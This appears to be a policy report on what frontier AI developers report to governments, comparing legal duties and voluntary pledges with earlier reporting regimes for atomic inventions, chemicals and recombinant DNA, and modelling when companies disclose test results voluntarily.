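# Frontier AI Developers' Reports to Government: Legal Duties and Negotiated Arrangements

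## What governments ask AI developers to report, and by what authority

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. Over the past few years, governments have asked these companies what their new models can do, how they control the risks and what has gone wrong. Sometimes a developer must answer under a reporting duty, which is a legal obligation to give a public authority specified information by a set time, with a penalty for failure. Often it answers under a negotiated arrangement, which is a pledge, memorandum or agreement under which it consents to disclose information and may stop without a legal penalty.

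Legal duties and negotiated arrangements both aim to close the gap between what a developer knows about its models and what the government knows. The developer builds a model, runs the first tests and has its own staff use it before anyone outside has seen it. Officials with so little information can miss a whole class of technology. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models (the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may entrench bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. Reports from developers are one way to get evidence before lawmakers decide whether to act.

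### A capability found before release

While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, it saw signs of very strong abilities, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on 24 February. In testing, the model could independently find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

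Anthropic announced this on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive security work. In June it released a related but restricted model, Fable 5, to the general public. The company therefore knew of the capability at least two months before it released a model of this class publicly.

Anthropic briefed senior US officials during this time, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, a company official told Defense One (2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed the briefings and said "the government has to know about this stuff", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). But no federal law specified whom the company had to tell, or when. Despite the briefings, CISA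 still had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June, Defense One (2026) reported that the agency had had full access for about a week, and that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for using it.

State officials were even further removed from the model. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives developers' reports under the state law SB 53, circulated an advisory about it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* describes the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks as something that "Anthropic claims".

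### Five kinds of information

Governments ask for five different things, and having one of them is a poor substitute for having another.

The earliest report in a model's development is notice that a company is training a large model. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Trump later rescinded, imposed such a duty in the US. The notice contains almost nothing about what the model can do, because nobody knows at that stage. It gives officials time to find testers, warn the agencies that may have to respond, and ask questions while the company can still change its plans.

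A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Officials can use it to hold the company to its own rules. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for models that speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross it, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Without the framework, an official would not know that the threshold existed or how close the model had come to it. Frameworks have limits, though. The most consequential choice about Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release, and Anthropic noted that this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements.

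A model report describes a single model's capabilities, risk assessments and safeguards. Developers file or publish it around the model's release. Officials can use it to compare the model with its predecessor and work out who needs to act. A system card is the public version. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) described the categories of information for governments to request as "relatively clear".

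*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little specific guidance on what developers should report about models they use internally to do AI research, generate training data or maintain their own infrastructure. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and the EU's code of practice requires model reports to describe how a model helps to develop other models, but neither specifies what developers must include. The paper proposes that developers state how long their internal models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how they have stress-tested their safeguards. Because some of this would alert competitors, for instance to a new training run well before release, the paper recommends giving the sensitive detail to regulators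 or trusted third parties and a summary to the public.

Incident reports concern what a model has done, while the other documents mostly concern what it might do. They let officials warn other possible victims and send help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported incident reporting, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome and that existing regulators could often deal with the harms such reports reveal. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", while the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report a "serious incident", which covers a different set of events.

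Pre-deployment access means letting an outside body test a model before its public release. It is the only arrangement in which officials do not depend on the company's description. US intelligence agencies tested Mythos together with Anthropic, and within hours the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems, according to an official quoted in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic could not have included this finding in a model report, because it could not have tested classified systems on its own. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's account was narrower, since finding a flaw within hours does not mean exploiting it within hours. But a tester with access to a model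 learns little about how the company uses it in-house or about recent incidents at other firms.

### From request to licence

A government can ask for any of these things politely or with a threat of punishment, and there are several positions in between.

The mildest arrangement is a plain request, which a company can decline without breaking a promise. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, amounts to a standing request. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials finalised the framework in August. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it was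 hard for outsiders to know what the government was asking developers for.

A public pledge puts a company's reputation at stake, because everyone can see when the company breaks its word. On 29 September 2026, six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A signed agreement is more detailed and can specify which versions of a model the company hands over, who may see the results and what stays confidential. The US and British testing institutes get much of their access under such agreements.

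Governments can also attach disclosure conditions to the money they spend. An agency may refuse to fund a project or buy a product unless the company discloses certain information. The company can decline, so the agency's leverage depends on how much the company wants the funding or the sale.

A developer cannot opt out of a legal duty to report. Under SB 53, a covered developer must report or face a penalty. But a duty to report usually leaves the company free to release the model, whereas a licensing requirement bars it from acting until an authority agrees. Licensing is also a strong way to get information, because the authority can refuse to decide until the applicant has answered its questions.

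A government can move along this range quickly, as the United States did in June 2026. The June executive order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled the models for all users because it could not block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

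Also on 26 June, another developer announced that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. Compliance was formally voluntary, but the request came two weeks after the same government had in effect taken a competitor's product off the market, which the company almost certainly knew. Three bills now before Congress would write such power into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a full licensing regime and thereby "in effect" formalise what the administration already does.

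### Who can give orders

Command authority is the legal power to order a company to act or disclose information, and to punish refusal. The Commerce Department has this authority over exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can privately inform a company that an activity needs a licence, and that it has done so fairly regularly with chip exports to China.

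The limits of that power are less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the unsettled question of whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question into a model and reads the reply. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

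PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) places the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the same department. CAISSI has no such power. It assesses the safety of new models but needs developers' consent to obtain them. A draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISSI require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities.

CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their computer systems, but it could not order Anthropic to hand over Mythos. While it waited, other officials were negotiating for access. An account of a body's authority therefore has to state whom it can give orders to and about what.

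### Consensus and consent

Many international organisations have no authority to give companies orders, and they adopt their own rules by consensus. A rule passes unless a participant formally objects, so participants can let it pass by staying silent.

Rules made this way can still be binding, because consenting to the making of a rule is different from consenting to each act of compliance with it. Suppose forty governments adopt by consensus a treaty that requires each to notify the others of a dangerous accident within two days. Any of them could have vetoed the text while it was being negotiated. Once the treaty is in force, however, a government that has an accident must notify the others, and it breaches its obligation if it doesn't.

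A company that signs a pledge agrees to the text and then chooses each time whether to honour it. A state legislature can pass a law like SB 53 without developers' consent, and the developers it covers must comply. The June executive order combines features of both, since the President issued it on his own authority but participation is optional.

When a rule is adopted by consensus, any participant can threaten to object until the others weaken the text, so the rule is more likely to ask for too little than to lack binding force. The participants are normally states, so a government usually has to write the rule into domestic law before it binds a developer. The developer then has an ordinary reporting duty.

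### Four tests

How much of the gap a pledge or statute closes depends on whether the information arrives, whether it arrives in time, whether it is complete, and whether anyone can check it.

The government is made up of many offices, so a developer's report may not reach the one that needs it. In April, CISA received briefings from Anthropic but not the model itself. In June, senior officials reportedly learned from another US company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

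To be useful, an incident notice must arrive while other targets can still defend themselves, and a model report while someone can still change the release. The 30 days in the June executive order are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, but internal use can start much earlier. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, and partners had received the model on the day it was announced, a full 30 days would have begun on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff started using it.

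An official can see what is missing from a report if the law lists what it must contain, but a thin summary may well comply with a law that requires only a summary. This is why it matters that SB 53 and the EU code do not specify the details to be reported about internal use.

Checking claims is the hardest part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence. The same warning applies to governments' claims. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models over the reported bypass. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Commerce had not published its reasons when it gave the order,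 and outsiders could not tell who was right.

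## Why governments received reports on earlier technologies

Governments demanded reports on new technologies long before AI, and how they used the reports depended largely on why they wanted them. The US government asked about atomic research to keep the results secret, and about new chemicals to stop dangerous ones before anyone was exposed to them. Biologists had to describe their genetic engineering experiments because the government was funding those experiments. Other schemes, such as those in aviation, collect reports of accidents and near misses to help prevent future accidents.

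### Atomic energy

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nearly all atomic energy work in the United States under government control. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Private researchers could produce the material only on a small scale, and nobody could make a weapon from it without the Commission's permission. A private inventor might still find a better way to enrich uranium, so Congress added a reporting duty.

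Anyone who made an invention or discovery useful for producing fissionable material, or for using it in a weapon, had to send the Commission a complete description within 60 days. For new work, the 60 days began when the inventor finished it or, if later, first had reason to believe it was useful for those purposes. A patent application filed in time also satisfied the duty, and the patent office had to give the Commission access to such applications. Wilful failure to report could bring a $5,000 fine and two years in prison, or 20 years if the inventor meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

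Much of what inventors reported would have counted as "restricted data", which covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Disclosing such data in order to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, but those who had filed their reports could apply for an award. To check what people told it, the Commission could subpoena documents, and it had to make frequent inspections of private laboratories that produced fissionable material.

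Congress let the Commission require reports on uranium and thorium only after they had been mined, and not where the Commission thought reporting would discourage prospectors from looking for new deposits.

The Commission had reporting duties of its own. Before it could license any civilian use of atomic energy, it had to send the President a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress, which had 90 days in session to object by passing a law.

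Congress acted about a year after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, before a private nuclear industry existed and before any other country had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, helped by spies inside the wartime American project. A duty to report inventions could have done little to stop the spies, since it works only on people who are willing to comply or afraid of getting caught. The duty outlasted the government's monopoly, and *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) quotes the later version, which gives inventors 180 days to report.

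### Secret patents

Congress had restricted other kinds of inventions before 1946. In July 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, it authorised the patent office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how examiners forwarded defence-related applications to a special office, where technical staff from four agencies read them. A recommendation from any one agency could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It cancelled most of them in November 1945 and kept fewer than 800, mainly on nuclear energy.

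The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now in the U.S. Code under *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, made the system permanent. If the head of the patent office thinks publishing a private invention "might" harm national security, the office shows the application to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would be harmful, the office must issue a secrecy order. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An owner who knowingly publishes the invention in violation of the order can lose the rights to it and go to prison for up to two years.

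A secrecy order can cover an invention that a private person developed without government support. The mildest type limits exports but lets the owner use the invention in ordinary business, while the strictest requires secure storage and forbids all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Two inventors who sought compensation from the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect, according to patent office figures in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40.

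Reports plainly led to action here, and the action seems to have worked. Gross found that new technical terms from the titles of secret wartime patents rarely appeared in print until after the war. But secrecy also had drawbacks. Companies that had received many secrecy orders shifted their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960, and later inventors built less on patents that had stayed secret for a long time. National Cash Register risked losing its patent rights in Britain because the American order forbade it to pursue an application there.

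The system also depends on inventors choosing to apply for patents, because the patent office never sees an invention that a company keeps as a trade secret. Officials worried as early as August 1945 that a peacetime policy might lead inventors to keep their work secret. The atomic energy law avoided the problem by requiring a report whether or not the inventor wanted a patent.

### New chemicals

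The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures or imports a new chemical. Congress wanted chemicals checked before they came into wide use, as asbestos had for fireproofing and insulation before its dangers became known. The law's drafters reasoned that intervening at this stage would also be least disruptive, because no jobs or factories yet depended on the product.

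According to EPA, the notice must identify the chemical and describe how the company will make it, how much it will make and what the chemical will be used for. It also covers byproducts, disposal, releases into the environment and the people likely to be exposed. The company must include any test results it has on health or environmental effects, and describe other relevant data it knows of or could reasonably find.

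Under the original law, EPA had 90 days to respond and could extend this by up to 90 more. If it did nothing, the company could start manufacturing. *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1983) describes what else EPA could do. It could regulate a chemical that it concluded would pose an unreasonable risk. If it had too little information to judge, and the chemical might pose such a risk or many people would be exposed to it, EPA could restrict or ban the chemical until the company supplied more. It could also allow the planned use and require another notice before any "significant new use". In one case, EPA let a company sell a new compound to professional cleaners but, because it was worried about consumers, required more toxicity data before any new use.

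TSCA required companies to hand over the test results they had, but EPA could not make them run tests merely because a chemical was new. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, examined 740 notices and found that about half contained no toxicity data. Only 17% included any test related to cancer, birth defects or mutations, the three effects that the law had singled out. But more than 90% gave the chemical's identity, expected volume and likely uses, which the law specifically listed.

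The gap had not closed two decades later. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, reported EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. When a notice lacked test data, EPA compared the new chemical with similar molecules that had already been tested. A 2001 study of the method on polymers found it highly accurate in predicting toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases in predicting effects on algae growth. EPA thought its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but nobody had validated their overall accuracy for regulatory use.

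EPA could telephone the company and ask for more data, and it said that most companies cooperated. If a company did not, EPA had to issue an order, which required grounds for concern or the prospect of widespread exposure. EPA therefore had to justify the order without the data that would have shown whether it was warranted. The Office of Technology Assessment found that some companies that received early orders withdrew their notices instead of paying for tests. This kept the chemicals off the market without anyone learning whether they were dangerous. The European Economic Community instead required a set list of tests, with more as production grew.

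A notice could also go out of date. According to an earlier GAO review, once EPA had finished reviewing a chemical, anyone could make it for any purpose and in any quantity without telling the agency again, unless EPA had written a rule on significant new uses of that chemical. By the end of fiscal 1983, EPA had not written such a rule for any new chemical.

Under a separate TSCA duty, a company that later obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must report it to EPA. This applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, but a company that never tests a chemical may have nothing to report. Companies can also withhold information. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. The information included evidence from 1981 that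 PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. EPA received that evidence some twenty years late, although the duty to report had existed throughout.

EPA often did not pass on the information it received. About 95% of notices contained something that the company claimed was confidential, and EPA generally could not share such material with state agencies, some of which wanted toxicity data for their emergency plans. The historian Angela Creager argues that both the law and the way officials carried it out produced the shortage of public data, which she calls "institutionalized ignorance".

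Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, a company can no longer start manufacturing a new chemical just because the review period has run out. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2024) explains that the agency must reach one of five conclusions about the chemical's risk and take the action that conclusion requires. If EPA finds the information insufficient, it must restrict the chemical, so missing data, which used to work in the company's favour, can now delay the product. EPA also warns companies that it may substitute default values for details missing from a notice.

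TSCA came too late for EPA to screen existing chemicals before they were sold. About 62,000 were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and by 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of them. By 2006 it had banned or limited the production of only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under TSCA, according to GAO. EPA's record on new chemicals was uneven, but a notice gave it the chance to act before people were exposed.

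### Genetic engineering

Scientists themselves gave the first warning about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

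About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, but that some experiments were too dangerous to attempt. In June 1976 the NIH turned this agreement into guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities.

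A researcher who wanted an NIH grant had to describe the planned experiments and the precautions. A committee at the researcher's institution certified that the laboratory was suitable, and NIH reviewers checked whether the containment was strict enough. The NIH could require this without a new law because it could refuse to pay. It had less control over what researchers did once they had the money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted gene therapy with recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval. The NIH investigated after press reports, and Cline lost several grants.

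Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everyone, but passed none. Some local governments adopted their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose 1977 ordinance also covered private laboratories. In 1978, the NIH extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA work at any institution it funded to do such research, whoever paid for the project. In 1980, it added a procedure for companies to submit projects voluntarily, with protection for their trade secrets.

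Some companies voluntarily submitted projects to the NIH for review. Eli Lilly and Genentech, which were developing bacteria that produced human insulin, sought approval to grow them in batches larger than the ten litres that the NIH guidelines normally allowed. A review could reassure the public and weaken the case for a law, and it might help a company defend itself in court if something went wrong. But the NIH could not inspect a company's plant or fine it for breaking the guidelines, and it had no way of knowing about projects that companies did not disclose.

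The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, as the feared accidents did not happen and scientists concluded that they had overestimated many of the risks. Among these cases, this is the clearest example of officials receiving reports before any known harm. It helped that the researchers had raised the alarm and that so many of them depended on a single funder. For commercial products, the government eventually imposed a legal duty to report. A 1997 rule under TSCA, the chemicals law, requires companies to notify EPA at least 90 days before they manufacture certain genetically engineered microorganisms.

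### Software from a few companies

Frontier AI developers raise most of their money privately, so conditions on research grants would not apply to them. They can also keep their methods as trade secrets, so the patent office is a poor place to look for their most sensitive work. A duty to notify the government before release, like the one for chemicals, would suit these developers better but would need to work differently for AI.

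A molecule stays the same after EPA reviews it, even if people find new uses for it, but a developer can change what an AI model is able to do after release by retraining it, connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing power for each task. New models also arrive quickly. A 90-day review that began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would still have been running when the company released Fable 5 to the public. A notice filed before release would therefore need regular updates, and officials would have to decide which changes were large enough to count as a new model.

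Because there are few frontier developers, an agency with enough technical staff could look closely at every frontier model. By contrast, companies were introducing more than 700 new chemicals a year in the early 2000s, and EPA fully reviewed only about a fifth of the notices it received. But an agency reviewing frontier models would have far less to compare them with than EPA did. EPA could often estimate a chemical's toxicity from similar chemicals, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that test data mattered most for unusual ones. Frontier models are nearly always unusual, since developers build them to do things that earlier models could not.

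Governments also need a way to tell which developers to ask. Under the atomic energy law, regulators could track uranium and plutonium. The computing power used to train a model is a less stable marker, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change the threshold and to replace the measure when it stops working.

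Chemical companies often had no test results to hand over because they had little reason to pay for tests. AI developers, by contrast, test their models constantly because they need to know what they are selling, so even a duty to share existing results would give governments a good deal of information. But developers would still choose which dangers to test for.

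## When a company discloses without being obliged to

AI developers already have many of the test results that governments want. Two economics papers from 1981 showed that, under certain conditions, a company will reveal what it knows without being ordered to, because outsiders will assume the worst if it stays quiet. Several of those conditions do not hold for frontier AI. If they all did, governments could wait for developers to publish and would have little need for reporting duties.

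### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of sealed boxes that could each hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. The seller knows that buyers reason like this, and so labels every box with the true number.

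The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose developers' models have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every developer knows its own score. Officials and customers assume a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. If everyone is silent, that average is 50, so developers scoring below 50 gain by publishing. Once they have published, the average among the rest is 75, so those between 50 and 75 gain by publishing too. The average then rises to 87.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the maximum score has nothing to gain by publishing.

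Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed the same situation as a "persuasion game", and one of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, the government does not need to require it, but he urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion because it fails when disclosure is costly.

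Milgrom's argument requires a regulator who can check the facts a firm reports and detect when it has left something out. This is difficult with AI, because a developer might run fifty evaluations of a model and publish ten, and outsiders would rarely know about the other forty. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An agency with time to study three test results out of ten would receive the three most reassuring. It could pick three itself, but only if it knew which ones mattered. To Grossman, disclosure laws seemed most useful where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", and officials are often in that position with a new model.

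Both papers also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws alarmed officials but also made the model valuable to security teams. A developer may publicise a dangerous ability because it attracts customers, or keep quiet about a reassuring test result because it shows the model is weak.

### What disclosure costs

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument, such as the expense of producing and checking the information or the advantage rivals gain from reading it. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show that companies then disclose only if their news is good enough to justify the cost.

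In the example, call the cost c and measure it in the same points as risk. Developers with scores above some cut-off t stay silent, so the average score of the silent is (t + 100)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

t + c = (t + 100)/2, which gives t = 100 − 2c.

If c is 20, the cut-off is 60. A developer that scores 60 ends up with 60 + 20 = 80 if it publishes, and outsiders would also treat it as an 80 if it stayed silent. The riskiest 40% stay silent, although officials most need to hear from them. If c is 50 or more, nobody publishes.

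Companies do seem to behave this way when information is commercially sensitive. Smith cites studies that found firms often redact details from contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places and times when investors ask for them on conference calls.

### Companies that have not tested

A developer may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. A company with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never looked for any.

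Suppose publishing is free and there are 200 developers, of which half have measured their risk. The 100 untested developers have an average score of 50. Tested developers above the cut-off t also stay silent. There are 100 − t of them, with an average score of (100 + t)/2. A developer at the cut-off must again do equally well either way, so t equals the average score of everyone who is silent:

t = [100 × 50 + (100 − t)(100 + t)/2] / [100 + (100 − t)].

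The cutoff score is about 58.6. About 59 tested developers publish and 41 stay silent, even though publishing would cost them nothing. Those 41 have an average score of about 79, but outsiders assume a score of 58.6 because they cannot distinguish them from the 100 developers that have not tested.

Even when only a few companies are untested, some tested companies can withhold their results and pass as untested. If the untested share is u, the cut-off is 100/(1 + √u). When u is 1%, about 9% of tested companies withhold their results.

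A duty to report, if officials could enforce it, would reveal the 41 hidden results, but it would also weaken the incentive to test. Without the duty, a developer that tests can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. Outsiders end up treating developers that test as 41 on average and those that don't as 59, so developers benefit from testing. Under the duty, outsiders know that a silent developer has not tested, and they treat it as a 50. Developers that test also average 50. A developer that cared only about how outsiders treated it would then have no reason to pay for a test, and officials could end up with less information than they would have without the duty.

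A duty to report therefore needs a duty to test, with a list of what to test for, like the one the European Economic Community had for new chemicals. Frontier developers have stronger commercial reasons to test how well a model writes code than to test whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

### How people read silence

So far the outsiders in these examples have drawn the right conclusions from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a second player then had to act. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory predicts that they would reveal nearly everything. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the second players to do, and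 on average their expectations were accurate. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Such trust can keep many more developers silent. Suppose again that publishing is free and every developer has tested. If outsiders always assume that a silent developer scores 50, the riskier half of developers stay silent. If half the audience is this trusting and the other half reasons correctly, the riskiest third, those scoring above about 67, stay silent.

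Officials who assess risks for a living may well be warier than the players in a laboratory experiment, but they get little of the feedback those players needed. An official who deals with a handful of developers learns what a company withheld only if an incident, a leak or a later test exposes it, which could take years.

### Confidential reports

Developers may be more willing to report to an agency in confidence because rivals will not see the report. If confidentiality cut the cost in the earlier example from 20 to 5, the cut-off would rise from 60 to 90, and only the riskiest 10% would stay silent.

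That calculation assumes that the developer cares as much about the agency's opinion as about the public's. When a report is confidential, customers and investors cannot reward a developer for a good score, so the agency has to provide the incentive. Suppose the agency's opinion matters only a tenth as much. Even a developer with a score of 0, whose standing would improve by 50 points, would value that gain at 5, which only just covers the cost of reporting. Nobody else would report. Confidential voluntary reporting therefore suits an agency that can reward or penalize a company, such as by buying its product or restricting its exports. An agency with no such power may learn more when developers publish.

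### Lawsuits

The prospect of lawsuits can encourage or discourage disclosure. If injured people can use a report as evidence, reporting is riskiest for the developers with the worst news. The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, since a company that has never tested for a danger has no damaging results on file. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by barring the use of reports in court, though victims may then find it harder to prove their case.

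A company may also be sued for keeping quiet. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled a firm that runs this risk when it withholds bad news. The firm has a reason to reveal bad news quickly, so outsiders can take silence as a good sign, and the firm has less need to publish good news. They conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive. Fear of litigation may help explain why managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models predict. Smith mentions it as one possible reason, along with the wish for a reputation for candour.

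But broad liability for omissions can lead companies to disclose more than readers can use. Grossman pointed out that when something goes wrong, buyers can sue over an undisclosed fact and search the seller's records for evidence. Sellers anticipate this and disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer tell good sellers from bad. A regulator with few staff would have the same trouble with a thousand-page model report.

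### When rivals stay silent

A developer's choice also depends on what its competitors have done. In the example where publishing costs 20, outsiders assume every developer scores 50 if none has published. A developer that really does score 50 would end up at 70 by going first, which is worse than staying at 50. Once all the developers scoring below 50 have published, those that haven't average 75, so the same developer is better off publishing and ending up at 70. Developers in the middle therefore wait for the safer ones to publish first.

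Developers as a group would prefer that none of them started publishing. Publishing changes which developers outsiders worry about, but the average score stays at 50. The 60% that publish each pay 20, an average of 12 across all developers. They would save that money if they all stayed silent, so a developer that breaks the silence may be unpopular with the others.

Whether a company discloses also depends on what rivals could do with the information. Smith explains that companies tend to publish good news that discourages competitors, such as a lead in technology, and to withhold good news that would encourage them, such as strong demand for a product that others could also make. An AI developer's report of a large jump in capability could both discourage rivals, by showing that the developer is ahead, and encourage them, by showing that a particular approach works.

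Bad news from elsewhere can prompt a silent company to disclose. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, examines firms whose investors do not know whether or when the firm has learned something. Bad market news can trigger an immediate announcement, while good market news delays it, so announcements come in clusters. If AI developers behave similarly, many voluntary reports will arrive just after an incident at another company has made silence look suspicious, although they would have been more useful to officials before the incident.

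### Pledges under the threat of a law

When silence doesn't arouse enough suspicion to make companies disclose, a government can bargain with them, as governments did over nanomaterials and the White House has done with AI developers. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analysed this kind of bargain for pollution. The company compares the terms offered with what it expects to happen if it refuses. If there is a 30% chance of a law that would cost it 100, refusing costs it 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. It will accept any terms that cost up to 30, if doing so removes the threat of the law.

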